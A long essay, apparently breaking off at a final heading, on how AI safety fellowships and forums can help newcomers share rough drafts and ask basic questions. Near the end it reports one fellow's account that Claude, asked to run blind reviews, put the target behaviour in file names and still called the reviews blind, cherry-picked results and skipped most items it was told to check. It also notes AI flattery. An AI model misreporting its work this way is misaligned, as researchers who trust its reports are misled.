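*Which Is More Productive, Writing in Binge Patterns of Creative Illness* (Boice, 1997) compared new professors who wrote in binges with matched peers who wrote in short daily sessions. The binge writers wrote far less, had fewer papers accepted and scored higher on a measure of depression. Boice did not assign the writing patterns, though, so some professors may have written in binges because they were depressed or far behind.

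Sword also collected her own data in 15 countries, interviewing 100 successful researchers and giving questionnaires to 1,223 academics and other university writers, most of them volunteers at her writing workshops. Only 12.8% of the interviewees and 11.5% of the questionnaire respondents wrote, or aimed to write, every weekday. A computer scientist told her that short sessions suited him badly because he had to recover the whole context of the task each time. Her figures show that people can succeed without writing daily, but they can't show whether a particular person who keeps putting off a paper would finish sooner with a schedule.

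Trials of writing groups are more recent. In one, *Doctoral writing workshops*, Sarnecka, Silva and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned doctoral students either to a five-week, 30-hour workshop led by faculty or to wait for a later one. The students wrote together, learned about types of academic writing and exchanged comments on drafts. Afterwards they enjoyed writing more, found it easier, planned more and could work productively in shorter blocks of time. The preprint also reports that they produced more new writing about their research than the control group. The benefits lasted for at least another five weeks in a group that the students ran themselves. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits the kind of selective reporting described earlier. However, most outcomes were self-reported, and the trial can't separate the effect of company from that of instruction or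 feedback.

The other studies had no control group:

- Proulx, Rubio and colleagues (2023), in *Shut Up & Write!® builds writing self-efficacy and self-regulation in early-career researchers*, ran 12 weeks of group writing sessions on Zoom for medical students and junior faculty. Of the 47 people who expressed interest, 37 completed the first survey. The researchers measured attitudes and habits, which may not lead to finished papers.
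- *First-year evaluation of a campus-wide, cross-disciplinary scholarly writing development program* had 29 participants, of whom 18 answered a survey. Accountability to the group was useful to 89% of them, and setting a weekly writing schedule to 56%.
- TAA's *5 Approaches to writing group success* (2014) reports that 48 women on a medical faculty went from 1.5 papers a year to 4.5 after joining a writing group. People may join such a group just when they have results to publish, and output often grows with experience anyway, so the group can't take credit for the whole increase.

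The evidence in these studies is slightly stronger for being answerable to somebody than for any particular timetable. So a fellowship could have fellows swap outlines in pairs on a fixed date, perhaps in week six or seven. MATS already asks for a research plan about halfway through, and a fellow could write it as a list of claims with the evidence for each, leaving blanks where the evidence doesn't exist yet.

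### Fixing the story too soon

Early writing can also do harm. A fellow who writes down a claim in week six may spend the remaining weeks defending it, especially if the mentor liked it. Nanda recommends building a paper around a narrative, but he says one of the main traps of this approach is the temptation to ignore contradictory results. He also warns that people who plan for a conference from the beginning may choose questions because they look good, or collect the kind of evidence reviewers like. He generally advises his fellows to spend most of the project doing the best science they can and to package it for a conference near the end. If the packaging made the paper worse, they can undo it in the version they post publicly.

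The usual reply is that the fellow already has a story in mind, and writing it down makes it easier to attack. This is convincing for a list of claims, which takes ten minutes to replace, but much less so for a polished introduction with finished figures, which the fellow has worked hard on and will be reluctant to throw away. That suggests writing claims and evidence early but leaving the polish until the main tests are done.

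It can also be too early to write claims. Nanda thinks someone can start a paper once they have learned something and could explain it clearly to another person, and he tells beginners on projects of a few days not to worry about write-ups at all. A fellow who is still exploring in week three can share a log, and shouldn't have to invent a thesis for it. Reading-heavy projects are different, since the organiser of the 2022 programmes wanted fellows to write so they would find out what they still needed to read.

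A fellow can make an early outline safer by writing under each claim what result would make them drop it. In the flattery example, this might be "a one-sentence instruction works as well". Writing this before running the comparison will make it much harder for the fellow to explain away a score of 21%.

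## Posting drafts in public

An early outline usually goes to a mentor and perhaps a few peers. Newcomers who work independently may have neither, and even a good mentor doesn't know everyone who has tried a similar experiment. A public draft can reach strangers who have tried one. It also shows any weak work to a wider audience, including people who may later consider the newcomer for a job.

### From private document to paper

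There are several steps between a private document and a paper, and each has different readers.

| Form | Who reads it | What usually comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | The author, perhaps with a language model | The author's own doubts and the model's comments |
| Shared draft | A mentor, peers, a few people the author asks by name | Comments on particular lines, often within days |
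| Short forum note | Whoever is browsing the site that day | A reply or two, or nothing |
| Full forum post | Regular readers, and later people searching for the topic | Votes, some comments, an occasional private message |
| Workshop paper | A few assigned reviewers, then people at the workshop | Short written reviews, weeks later, and conversations at a poster |
| arXiv paper | Researchers who follow the subject | Emails and citations, often nothing |

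Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Workshops, which are small meetings attached to large conferences, are the only public venue where someone has agreed in advance to read the work. A researcher who wants detailed comments will probably get more from three people with access to a shared document than from an arXiv paper, which is often too finished for anyone to suggest a different experiment.

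Neel Nanda advises newcomers who find publishing intimidating to start with a private document and show it to friends or collaborators. But he strongly encourages them to aim to publish something, because public work is their best credential, whether or not they are on a prestigious PhD programme. He also thinks people overestimate the standard for workshop and arXiv papers, and that turning a good blog post into an arXiv paper takes little extra effort. This advice is partly about finished work rather than drafts. ArXiv is a bad place for a first draft because it keeps earlier versions of a paper even after the paper is withdrawn, whereas an author can edit or remove a forum post.

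### Draft Amnesty

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum is a discussion site run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and AI risk is one of its main subjects. Since 2022 it has held Draft Amnesty events, in which people publish posts that they consider unfinished, below their usual standard or too uncertain. The events first lasted a day and now last a week. In *Announcing*, the notice for the October 2025 event, Tremlett (2025) offers participants "reputational cover". A coloured tag marks each draft on the front page, and readers can filter the drafts out.

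Toby Tremlett, who runs the events, requires that a post at least be clear enough to follow. A bullet point can admit that the author meant to discuss a problem and gave up on the reading, but "Insert moral knowledge stuff" is too vague. By the same standard, a fellow could write "I haven't run the probe on the last word of the message, and it might do just as well", but not "controls go here".

EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)* page offered three versions of a notice that authors could paste at the top of their posts for the event. In one, the author asks for comments that develop the idea and explains that criticism won't be as useful yet. In another, the author welcomes the usual constructive feedback, and in the last, the author invites readers to "fire away". The gentlest version might suit a half-formed argument about policy, but it suits an experiment less well, because the most useful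 comment on an early result is often that the result is an artefact.

The early-2025 event produced 52 posts, of which 14 reached at least 50 karma, the forum's running total of readers' votes. In *All Forum events I've been involved in retrospective* (2025), Tremlett says he is very likely to include a post with more than 50 karma in the forum's digest. He also gives figures for three "debate weeks", when the forum put a question to its readers and invited posts and votes on it. They make a useful comparison:

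| Event | Posts | Posts around or above 50 karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Amnesty, early 2025 | 52 | 14 (27%) | no figure |
| Debate on AI welfare | 29 | 7 (24%) | 221 |
| Debate on animal welfare and global health | 25 | 17 (68%) | 814 |
| Debate on existential choices | 14 | 3 (21%) | 457 |

Drafts were about as likely to do well as posts in two of the three debate weeks, though the debate weeks took Tremlett more work to organise. But karma is a rough measure of quality. Tremlett suspects that people vote a post up to the score they think it deserves and then stop, so a post can reach 60 on its first day and have many later readers who don't vote. The events also covered every subject on the forum. Of the two people who publicly promised drafts under the October announcement, one was considering a post on the worldview behind AI safety and the other was writing about why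 people should change banks.

It is harder to tell whether the amnesty produces posts that would not otherwise exist. Tremlett published something he had worked on for months and would otherwise have kept back, and he says many of the most successful posts came from people who had been unsure about them. He spent most of his organising time encouraging people to post, yet most posts came from people he hadn't prompted. They may have responded to the amnesty itself or been about to post anyway. Some people might also save up drafts for the next event. Tremlett planned a second event in 2025 to see whether it would attract a similar number of posts. That would show whether people run out of old drafts, but not whether they had delayed new ones.

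Based on his figures, each draft had very roughly 30 readers on average, if each reader spent seven minutes on it. The posts accounted for 13.2% of the time people spent on the forum that week. Three weeks in the following month averaged about 1,390 hours each, so if the amnesty week was similar, people spent roughly 180 hours on the drafts, or three and a half hours on each. Readership varied widely, and a technical post may have had far fewer readers who could judge it.

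The comment figures suggest that organisers can get more people to comment. In the later debates, voters could attach a comment to their vote, and the site displayed it in a discussion thread. For the debate on existential choices, Tremlett also arranged for experts to argue in the comments during a fixed period, and that post drew 145 comments. A fellowship could copy this on a small scale by asking three researchers to discuss its fellows' drafts in the comments on a particular afternoon.

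### Short notes, confidence statements and sprints

Both the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, have a place for short notes. They now call them "quick takes", and used to call them "shortform". A quick take needs no title, introduction or conclusion, so it suits one odd plot or a single doubt. The fellow with the probe could write: "A probe on the end-of-message marker gets 94%. On the last word it gets 93%. Has anyone found a chat model where the marker matters?" Someone who knows the answer can give it in a sentence. (Public threads for basic questions are a related idea, which the next section covers.)

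It's hard to know how often quick takes get an answer. Tremlett counts quick takes and ordinary comments together, with an average of 86.5 a day on the EA Forum during its 2023 fundraising season and 59.5 during the 2024 one. These figures show only that there was less conversation in the second year.

Many longer posts on these sites open with a note, often headed "epistemic status", on how far readers should trust them. It might read, "Two weeks' work on one small model. I'm fairly confident the effect is real, but I haven't ruled out a formatting bug." Such a note makes it less embarrassing to be wrong, and it can direct readers to the weakest part of the post. "Low confidence, just some thoughts" also reduces the embarrassment but doesn't show readers what to check, so a newcomer who wants corrections should name the explanation they haven't tested.

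Short research sprints make it easier for newcomers to share rough work. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, runs weekend sprints in which teams work on a theme and submit a short report to judges. Nobody expects a two-day report to be complete, and the judges have agreed to read it. However, a weekend rarely leaves time for careful controls, and judges comparing dozens of reports may favour striking results, which are also the most likely to be wrong. A sprint's value depends more on how many teams continue their projects or have others build on them than on how many people attend.

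### Feedback before publication

LessWrong authors can also get comments on a post before publishing it. In *PSA*, a 2025 notice, Justis explains that a button in the post editor opens a chat with him. He is a professional editor who comments on anything from typos to whether the argument makes sense, and he aims to reply within about a day. The service is free to users because LessWrong pays him. Authors can ignore his comments and don't have to credit him.

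Heavy use doesn't seem to be a problem, since only one person had been asked to slow down in four years. Justis thinks users worry too much about whether they are using the service correctly. Ethan Perez similarly finds that people book too few calls on his open calendar. Justis offers the same service on the EA Forum, where demand seems lower, since he writes that "occasionally, someone" clicks the button rather than "many people".

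The newcomers who might benefit most from an editor's feedback often can't get it automatically, because LessWrong requires 100 karma and the EA Forum 200. The LessWrong team set its threshold to reserve the service for people who had already put some effort into the site, and said it might make exceptions, particularly for researchers who had written a lot elsewhere. It also pointed out that people can earn 100 karma just by commenting. A newcomer could spend a few weeks leaving useful comments on other people's posts and then get an editor's opinion on their own first post.

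An editor and a mentor catch different problems. According to *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users*, many requests are for proofreading and clearer language. Justis says he can follow most technical posts, but he would be less likely than an interpretability researcher to notice a missing baseline. The private, staged drafts described in the previous section are better for catching problems like that.

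Before this, Aaron Gertler, a moderator who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, had offered free comments on EA Forum drafts. He reports in *Editing available for EA Forum drafts* that he asked the 70 people he had helped by November 2020 how satisfied they were. The 39 who replied gave him an average of 8.3 out of 10. One said his objections had exposed weak points in the argument, and another valued his encouragement to contact specific people directly. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and nobody compared their posts with posts he hadn't read. The service stopped in December 2021 when he left his job, although he said it was in wide demand.

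Comments can also make an author less likely to publish. One LessWrong user praised Justis's feedback for prompting "a minor cascade of realizations" about what to change, then got busy and left the draft unpublished. The feedback may still have been useful if it showed the author that the argument needed more work.

### What holds early-career researchers back in public

In July 2026, Chakraborty, Wyrich and colleagues reported interviews with 18 PhD students about what made them want to share their research and what stopped them, in *Motivations and Barriers to Communicating Software Engineering Research*. They had emailed 108 people whose work had been accepted for doctoral symposia at two leading software engineering conferences in 2024 and 2025. Sixteen agreed to an interview, and the researchers added two pilot participants from their own networks. Two researchers grouped the answers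 into themes and sent all the students a summary. Seven replied and largely recognised their own experience in it.

Some students feared senior researchers. One thought juniors stay quiet because a senior might respond badly, and said someone with great expertise could destroy their work in a minute. Another had been asked whether their project was really a computer science PhD. A third had expected peaceful discussion on social media but saw it turn into attacks and insults. But one student found academics kind even when they criticised.

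Getting no response also discouraged students. The one who feared having their work destroyed had posted results for working engineers, but nobody commented, and the engineers gave feedback only once, at an in-person talk. Another student would feel anxious if ten months of posting led to nothing. Some put off posting. "I'm gonna do it, I'm gonna do it, and then the time passes," one said.

These fears call for different remedies. A "draft" tag may soften criticism, but it won't attract readers and might lead people to skip the post. Arranging for people to read the post prevents silence, but a nervous newcomer still has to face the senior people they were afraid of. A student who keeps postponing may need a deadline more than reassurance, and Draft Amnesty provides one. Tremlett also offers to check up on people who promise a draft in the comments.

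Ten of the 18 students mentioned language, cultural differences or social anxiety as a major challenge, and 11 mentioned a lack of guidance and training. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are. The most reluctant students may never have applied, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that their sample may contain unusually confident students, since all the recruits had submitted work to a major conference.

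The study's findings apply only partly to AI safety newcomers. The study covered research communication in general, through conferences, LinkedIn, blogs and papers, rather than unfinished drafts specifically. Many of the students also wanted to reach engineers in industry, who had little time for academic papers. LessWrong readers will at least read a long technical post, so getting no response may be less common there. The fear of a senior person's reply probably applies better, because a newcomer in a small field may one day want a job from whoever replies.

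### What a public draft can cost

LessWrong's moderators can reject a newcomer's first post before it appears. They hold new users to a higher standard, compare a first post to a job application, and keep a public list of the posts they reject. A tag or a modest opening may not be enough to get a rough first post accepted. A pseudonym protects the newcomer's name but makes the post less useful as a credential. The risk to a career is probably smaller than it feels, since the employers MATS interviewed relied mainly on references from people who had worked with the candidate. For someone without such a reference, however, a public post may be most of what an employer sees.

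A draft posted in public is more likely to get no response than to be attacked. Suppose it has 30 readers, as in the estimate above, and each has a 2% chance of leaving a comment that improves the work. The chance of at least one such comment is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and it falls to 18% if only ten of the readers know the subject. Asking three people by name, each with an even chance of replying usefully, gives an 88% chance of at least one useful reply. These percentages are invented, but asking directly would be more likely to get useful feedback under most plausible ones. It makes sense to do both, by posting the draft and sending the link to three people with one question each.

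Drafts also take readers' time. The 180 hours in the estimate are well spent if they lead to corrections or save someone from repeating an experiment, but less so if the posts merely replace better reading. Tremlett thinks it would be a failure if drafts took too large a share of attention while being worse than ordinary posts. He expects them to be worse if the forum encourages people well enough during the rest of the year. The filter helps, as does stating in the first sentence what the author wants to know, because readers who can't answer can stop there.

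Some results should not be public. A mentor asked two MATS fellows not to publish their result on deception in GPT-3, and the request came in time only because they had not yet posted it. An author can publish a private draft later but can't recall a public one once others have copied it. Authors are poor judges of how dangerous their own work is, so a newcomer whose draft explains how to make a model more dangerous or get past a safeguard should ask someone else before posting even a quick take.

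One student in the interviews also described the fear of being scooped, in which people accidentally share a new idea with an unfriendly audience and then see someone else publish it first. Chakraborty and colleagues quote this as a worry and don't say how often it happens. A large team could finish a newcomer's experiment faster than the newcomer can, and an idea is easiest to take when it is posted before any work has been done on it.

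But secrecy only delays two people finding out that they have the same idea. The sociable MATS fellow found out early, over dinner, and lost nothing by dropping two ideas. A dated public post also gives the newcomer some evidence of having had the idea first. A sensible compromise is to discuss a bare idea with a mentor and a few trusted peers, then post once there is a first result and the code to reproduce it.

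Newcomers' drafts now compete with text written by language models. EA Forum (2026) updated its policy in July because many authors had disclosed their AI use inaccurately. Some people who hadn't used AI for writing added needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it heavily. The forum is now trying out automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, a detector its moderators had found remarkably accurate. LessWrong announced changes to its rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Its moderators say that a first post written partly by AI will probably not meet the standard for new users.

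Moderators may mistake an honest newcomer's draft for generated text if the newcomer is not a native English speaker and asks a model to rewrite it. Nine of the 18 students in the interview study described language as a barrier, and one found AI tools helpful for writing posts. Such students might do better to post awkward English with real plots, code and failed runs, which are harder to fake than fluent paragraphs.

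### Whether public drafts improve the final work

There seems to be no controlled study, in AI safety or elsewhere, showing that publishing a draft improves the final version. The organisers' figures cover posts, votes, time and satisfaction, but not whether readers found errors in a draft or whether the author fixed them.

Preprints, papers posted before peer review, are the nearest large-scale equivalent to public drafts. Readers can comment under each paper on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, but most papers never receive a comment. Authors may get more feedback by email or on social media, which is harder to count. Comparing a preprint with its journal version wouldn't show how much readers' feedback changed the paper, because authors also make changes that peer reviewers demand. Preprints are usually complete papers, so readers see them after the researchers have made choices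 that would still be open in a draft from the third week of a project.

The forums could run a better test themselves by asking authors to volunteer drafts, then randomly assigning half of them to post publicly and half to send their drafts to three named readers. A month later, researchers who didn't know which group each draft came from could count the errors left in the revised versions. If the private group did as well, newcomers could get the same improvement without the risk of posting a draft publicly, although they would still need to publish something eventually to be noticed.

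## Making basic questions cheaper to ask

Newcomers may need to ask a basic question on their first day, before they have any work to share. Most basic questions take seconds to answer, but they become hard to ask in front of somebody who influences the newcomer's future. A programme can try to change how that person reacts, give newcomers someone else to ask, or point them to an AI assistant so that nobody sees them ask. Almost all the evidence on these approaches comes from companies and university courses, so applying it to AI safety fellowships is an extrapolation.

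### Mentors who admit mistakes

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks there. Members are confident that the others won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. Edmondson distinguished this from closeness, which can make people less willing to disagree, and from permissiveness or constant positivity. By her definition, a mentor can be blunt about a bad experiment and still run a safe team, as long as the fellow doesn't suffer for showing it.

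In an earlier study of hospital teams, Edmondson found that nurses in the same hospital expected very different reactions to a medication error. One said the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!" The second team's manager would probably hear about fewer errors, and might wrongly conclude that the team made fewer.

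For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. They rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" and reported how much their team engaged in "learning behaviour", which included asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Separately, two or three managers who received each team's work rated its learning behaviour.

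Teams that felt safer reported much more learning behaviour (a correlation of 0.80). The correlation with the outside managers' ratings was lower, at 0.60, but is better evidence because a team in a good mood might rate itself highly on everything. A team's confidence in its own ability had no association with learning behaviour once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety. If the same is true of fellowships, telling fellows they are talented will do less to encourage them to ask questions than showing them that nothing bad happens when they make a mistake.

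Her interviews included a case similar to newcomers holding back unfinished work. One product development team talked to more than a hundred customers and changed its project's goal as a result. A senior manager complained that another team had not checked with customers "until too far along". A member of that second team said some colleagues had been afraid of "getting their hands slapped" if they questioned the assignment.

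Teams whose leaders coached them more also felt safer (0.63). This doesn't show that coaching creates safety, because being a supportive leader is easier when the team is doing well. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (2022), Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant compared two habits leaders can adopt. One is seeking feedback by asking the team for criticism, and the other is sharing feedback by telling the team about criticism the leader has already received.

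Coutifaris and Grant first found that board members rated top management teams as psychologically safer when the chief executive more often sought feedback or shared feedback they had received. They then ran a field experiment that randomly assigned leaders to do one or the other. A year later, only sharing had made teams feel safer.

Two years after the experiment, the researchers interviewed leaders and employees to explain the results. Beasley's *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* reports that asking for feedback worked at first, but most leaders then became defensive or ignored what they heard. Leaders who shared criticism of themselves had publicly committed to continuing, and their employees began to reciprocate. Sharing didn't damage the leaders' reputation for competence.

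This suggests that ending every meeting with "any feedback for me?" is less effective than sharing criticism the mentor has received. It may be better to say, "A reviewer told me my last paper was missing a baseline. They were right, and it took me two weeks to fix." Some MATS research managers already collect fellows' feedback for mentors, so a mentor could read out one criticism at the next group meeting and say what will change. The sociable fellow from the January to March 2026 cohort noticed that MATS staff often changed something within six hours of receiving feedback, which made the fellow more willing to give feedback again.

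The experiment is a limited guide for mentors because it measured how safe people felt, and they might feel safer without asking more questions or doing better work. The advantage of sharing was that its effect lasted, which matters less in a programme of ten or twelve weeks. Asking for criticism might work well enough for that long, especially if the mentor visibly acts on the answers. The case for sharing is stronger for a doctoral supervisor, who will see the same student for years.

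Mentors can also ask naive questions themselves. One of the team leaders Edmondson observed asked in a meeting, "Am I missing the mark with how to proceed?" A mentor who says "remind me what the y-axis is" in front of fellows makes it easier for them to ask basic questions too. Neel Nanda goes further and posts unedited three-hour videos of himself reading famous papers and commenting as he goes, one of which has 30,000 views.

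But an expert risks almost nothing by asking a naive question, because everybody already knows they are an expert. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that basic questions are safe only for people with a reputation. Admitting a real mistake is more convincing because the expert actually failed at something. Mentors could also respond well when a newcomer asks the naive question, for example by answering it briefly and using the answer in the rest of the discussion. None of these studies tested naive questions separately, so this is only a guess about what newcomers would find persuasive.

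The content of one-to-one meetings may matter too. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial in a global healthcare company, with data on more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, managers in two groups received emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings. In one group, the emails told managers to invite employees to say what was important to them and where they needed support. These meetings increased psychological safety.

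An email takes very little staff time, so the result is encouraging for programmes with no spare staff. It also suggests a weakness in meetings that cover only last week's results, next week's plan and current blockers. Ethan Perez's free-form one-to-one every four weeks leaves room to talk about other things. In a shorter fellowship, a mentor might hold a meeting like this in the first or second week, before the fellow has decided which questions are safe to ask.

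### People who don't write the reference

Even a kind mentor's opinion affects whether a fellow gets an extension or a job, while a peer's opinion matters much less. Fellows also aren't competing very hard with one another, since most people who apply for the MATS extension get it.

Still, people can hesitate to ask a peer because they worry about being a burden. One student interviewed for *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (Hou, Mettille and colleagues, 2024) felt it was "kind of rude to continuously ask for more and more details". A friendly group can't entirely cure that worry, but a scheduled exchange might help, because both people have already set the time aside.

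In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues encouraged some workers at a sales company to discuss their sales techniques with a randomly chosen co-worker in short, scheduled meetings. Average sales revenue rose substantially and stayed higher after the experiment ended. Workers paired with high performers gained the most. These workers could presumably have talked to a better salesperson at any time, but many hadn't.

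A fellowship could copy this by pairing people at random for 20 minutes every Monday. Each person would bring one thing they think they should already understand but don't. As with compulsory check-ins, nobody would stand out by admitting to a gap.

The sales result may not transfer fully, because bad sales advice soon shows up in revenue, while two newcomers can agree on a wrong explanation of a plot and never find out. Pairing a newcomer with a fellow in the extension phase, who has already finished one project, would reduce this risk and come closer to the pairings that worked best in the experiment. Pairs could also bring their disagreements to the mentor. "We both thought this meant X, but the paper says Y" is easier to say than "I don't understand this," because two people share the embarrassment.

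Newcomers can also ask research managers, although the managers speak to the mentor too. A research manager can tell a newcomer whether the mentor minds questions about code, or who else in the building has used the same model.

Newcomers outside a programme have fewer people to turn to. Since 2022, LessWrong has hosted threads that invite any question about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work), especially basic ones. Asking what "misaligned" means under an ordinary post may suggest that the asker hasn't done the reading, but these threads invite such questions. Readers can also see other people's basic questions, which may encourage them to ask their own. In the 1992 experiment with observers, students asked more often after hearing that the previous participant had asked a lot.

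The questions remain public, but newcomers lose less by using a pseudonym here than on a draft, because they don't need credit for a basic question. A bigger limitation is that strangers can only answer questions that make sense without much background. They can explain why a system might resist being switched off, but a newcomer whose script returns the same number for every input probably needs help from someone who can see the code.

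An open thread also depends on knowledgeable volunteers repeatedly answering the same questions. Textbook questions are the easiest for an AI assistant to take over. A thread is more useful for disputed questions, because a newcomer can read several researchers arguing about the answer instead of getting one confident summary.

Fellowships could set up a Slack channel for basic questions, with the mentor posting the first few. Fellows who don't want to use their names could submit questions through an anonymous form, and the mentor could answer them at the weekly group meeting. In a stream with three fellows, the mentor will often guess who wrote what, so pooling questions from the whole cohort would protect anonymity better.

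### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant won't be writing a junior researcher's references, and it doesn't get tired of follow-up questions. The professors in *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) thought its constant availability was especially useful for students who had no one to talk to, for example because they were studying remotely or had social anxiety. An independent researcher in a city with no other AI safety researchers is in much the same position.

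*Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026) reports a small study that is the clearest recent test of whether an assistant makes students less reluctant to seek help. Gray and Hobbs built Beacon, an assistant for university programming modules. It searches the lecture slides, exercises and handbooks for passages relevant to a student's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Beacon shows its sources and tries to explain steps instead of handing over finished code.

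Before using it, most students said they felt comfortable asking lecturers for help. Yet 62.5% also said they sometimes avoided asking even when they needed to, and 75% reported anxiety when they didn't understand a topic. These percentages are best read as approximate because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 15 participants.

The 15 students then worked through six typical tasks with Beacon. Afterwards, 13 agreed that it made it easier to seek help privately, and eight agreed that it reduced their anxiety when they were unsure. Several described it as a first step before going to a lecturer. One had never programmed before and had been embarrassed to ask some first-year questions.

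This is weak evidence that Beacon would narrow the gap between students who ask for help and those who don't. The students were volunteers who received a £10 voucher and gave their opinions after one session, and there was no comparison group. Nobody measured whether they later approached lecturers more often, or whether the most anxious students benefited most. Four lecturers who reviewed Beacon also saw it as a first step, but noted that it had information about the course and not about the individual student. One participant complained that it gave enormous answers to small problems, which could make a shy student feel even further behind.

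Programmes could build something similar from a stream's reading list, the mentor's papers and the group's notes on its methods. A newcomer could then ask why the group uses one scoring rule and get an answer with a link to the page that explains it. Running it could cost very little. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports spending $53 on the language model for a programming exercise that 885 students completed over nine days. The staff time to write down what the group knows would probably cost much more.

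### Whether learners still ask people

AI assistants may reduce the number of questions put to other people. In Hou and colleagues' 2023 survey of 47 computing students, 23% asked ChatGPT for help at least daily, compared with 32% who asked friends and 70% who searched online. The multi-institution survey in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) still found AI ranked behind online search and friends, and its rise as a source of help seemed to have levelled off.

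Teachers report a bigger change. In *To Police or to Guide* (2026), most of the computer science instructors interviewed had noticed changes in how students learned together and sought help, including fewer questions on course forums. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) gives figures for one large programming course. Dividing its totals by enrolment gives these averages:

| Term | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
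|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | no figure |
| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | no figure |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Forum posts in the course fell by more than half in two years, and office-hour visits nearly halved between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The course didn't officially allow language models until autumn 2025, and visits rose that term, which suggests AI may not explain the declines. But the course also introduced retakes that term, which may have given students a new reason to visit. The instructors say they can't attribute causes without a control group.

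A fall in questions could be good. If the missing questions were about syntax, students got faster answers and instructors had more time for harder problems. A mentor with one hour a week for each fellow can use it better if they don't have to explain array shapes. The loss is serious only if newcomers also stop asking questions that a mentor can judge much better than a model, such as whether a result is worth pursuing.

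An assistant can also make answers too easy to get. Kapoor and colleagues' assistant gave hints by default, but students could press a "See Solution" button for complete code. Half of the 885 students pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. That 14% averaged 66 on supervised exams, while students who never pressed it averaged 73. Weaker students need more help, so the button may not have caused the difference. But these students could have used the hints and often chose the complete code instead, partly because they were short of time, as a fellow in week nine is.

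### Flattery and missed flaws

The physics professors found that AI could be too positive as a discussion partner and sometimes lacked context. Flattery is a particular problem for newcomers who use AI to avoid being judged, because they may need criticism more than reassurance. One professor had hoped students would use AI for Socratic dialogue, but they mostly gave it low-level technical tasks.

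In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he gets round this by writing prompts so that criticism will please the user. In the strongest version, the user tells the model that "some moron wrote this thing" and asks for a brutal but truthful response. In a milder one, the user says that a friend wrote it and would be sad to think anyone was holding back. In the gentlest, the user asks for help being sensitive to the writer's feelings while helping them grow. Nanda warns that the results can hurt if the user cares about the work, and that feedback on one of his own blog posts included a section headed "Air of Arrogance".

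A harsh prompt that implies the user despises the author can lead a model to invent faults to match that opinion, and a newcomer often can't tell these from real ones. Nanda suggests comparing responses to a harsher and a gentler prompt. An objection that appears in both deserves more attention. He also recommends giving an important question to several models, then asking one of them to weigh up all the answers, but models can share blind spots.

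Newcomers can also test an assistant before relying on it. They could take a short paper they understand well, remove the baseline from a copy, and ask for criticism of both versions. The assistant's praise of their own draft means little if it also praises the damaged copy, and its criticism means little if it finds serious faults in both versions. One test can't show how often the assistant will be right, but it takes ten minutes and gives a newcomer some idea of how much to trust its comments.

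The 2026 fellow's experience shows that an assistant can mislead someone who is trying to be careful. The fellow asked Claude to arrange blind reviews, in which a second copy of the model would compare two datasets without knowing which behaviour one of them was supposed to show. Claude frequently named the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. It also cherry-picked results and missed fairly simple flaws in experiments. When asked to check every item in a long list, it often looked at fewer than a tenth.

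The fellow used Claude Opus 4.6 and later 4.7, and warned that the details would soon be out of date. This is one person's account, and the fellow didn't try other companies' models on the same tasks. But the pattern is worrying because Claude could explain how a blind review works, so a newcomer who tested its understanding by asking questions would have been reassured. The fellow found the problems by checking the data, and only recognised them as a pattern late in the programme.

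Human feedback caught other mistakes. The fellow presented results to two mentors every Thursday, and sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have succeeded. That was unpleasant, but it limited the loss to a day. People at MATS also knew of useful unpublished datasets, which an assistant couldn't have told the fellow about.

### What the mentor no longer sees

A newcomer's basic questions also help the mentor. If a fellow asks in week two what a baseline is, the mentor knows to check every comparison the fellow makes. If the fellow asks an AI assistant instead, the mentor sees only a tidy plot. Some instructors in *To Police or to Guide* said they could no longer tell from submitted work who had learned the material and who needed help. One described students bringing in code they couldn't explain.

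Kapoor and colleagues point out that if an official assistant is too restrictive, students may switch to outside tools where teachers can't see what they ask. A fellowship that bans AI assistants for some kinds of work might likewise lead fellows to use them secretly, and they would then also hide how they did their research.

One remedy is for fellows to bring their mentor two or three questions they asked an AI assistant that week, along with the answers they weren't sure about. Fellows choose which questions to share, so most of the conversation stays private. The mentor can check a few answers and see roughly where the fellow's knowledge ends. Asking for the complete chat history would tell the mentor more, but fellows would again have to worry about being judged, and they would probably start using a personal account for embarrassing questions.

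Mentors can also ask fellows to explain a piece of their own code or predict what would happen if they changed it. A fellow who let an assistant write the code may be unable to answer, and it is much better to discover this in week three than at the symposium. Mentors should ask everyone, including the strongest fellows, so that the request doesn't look like an accusation.

### How to ask

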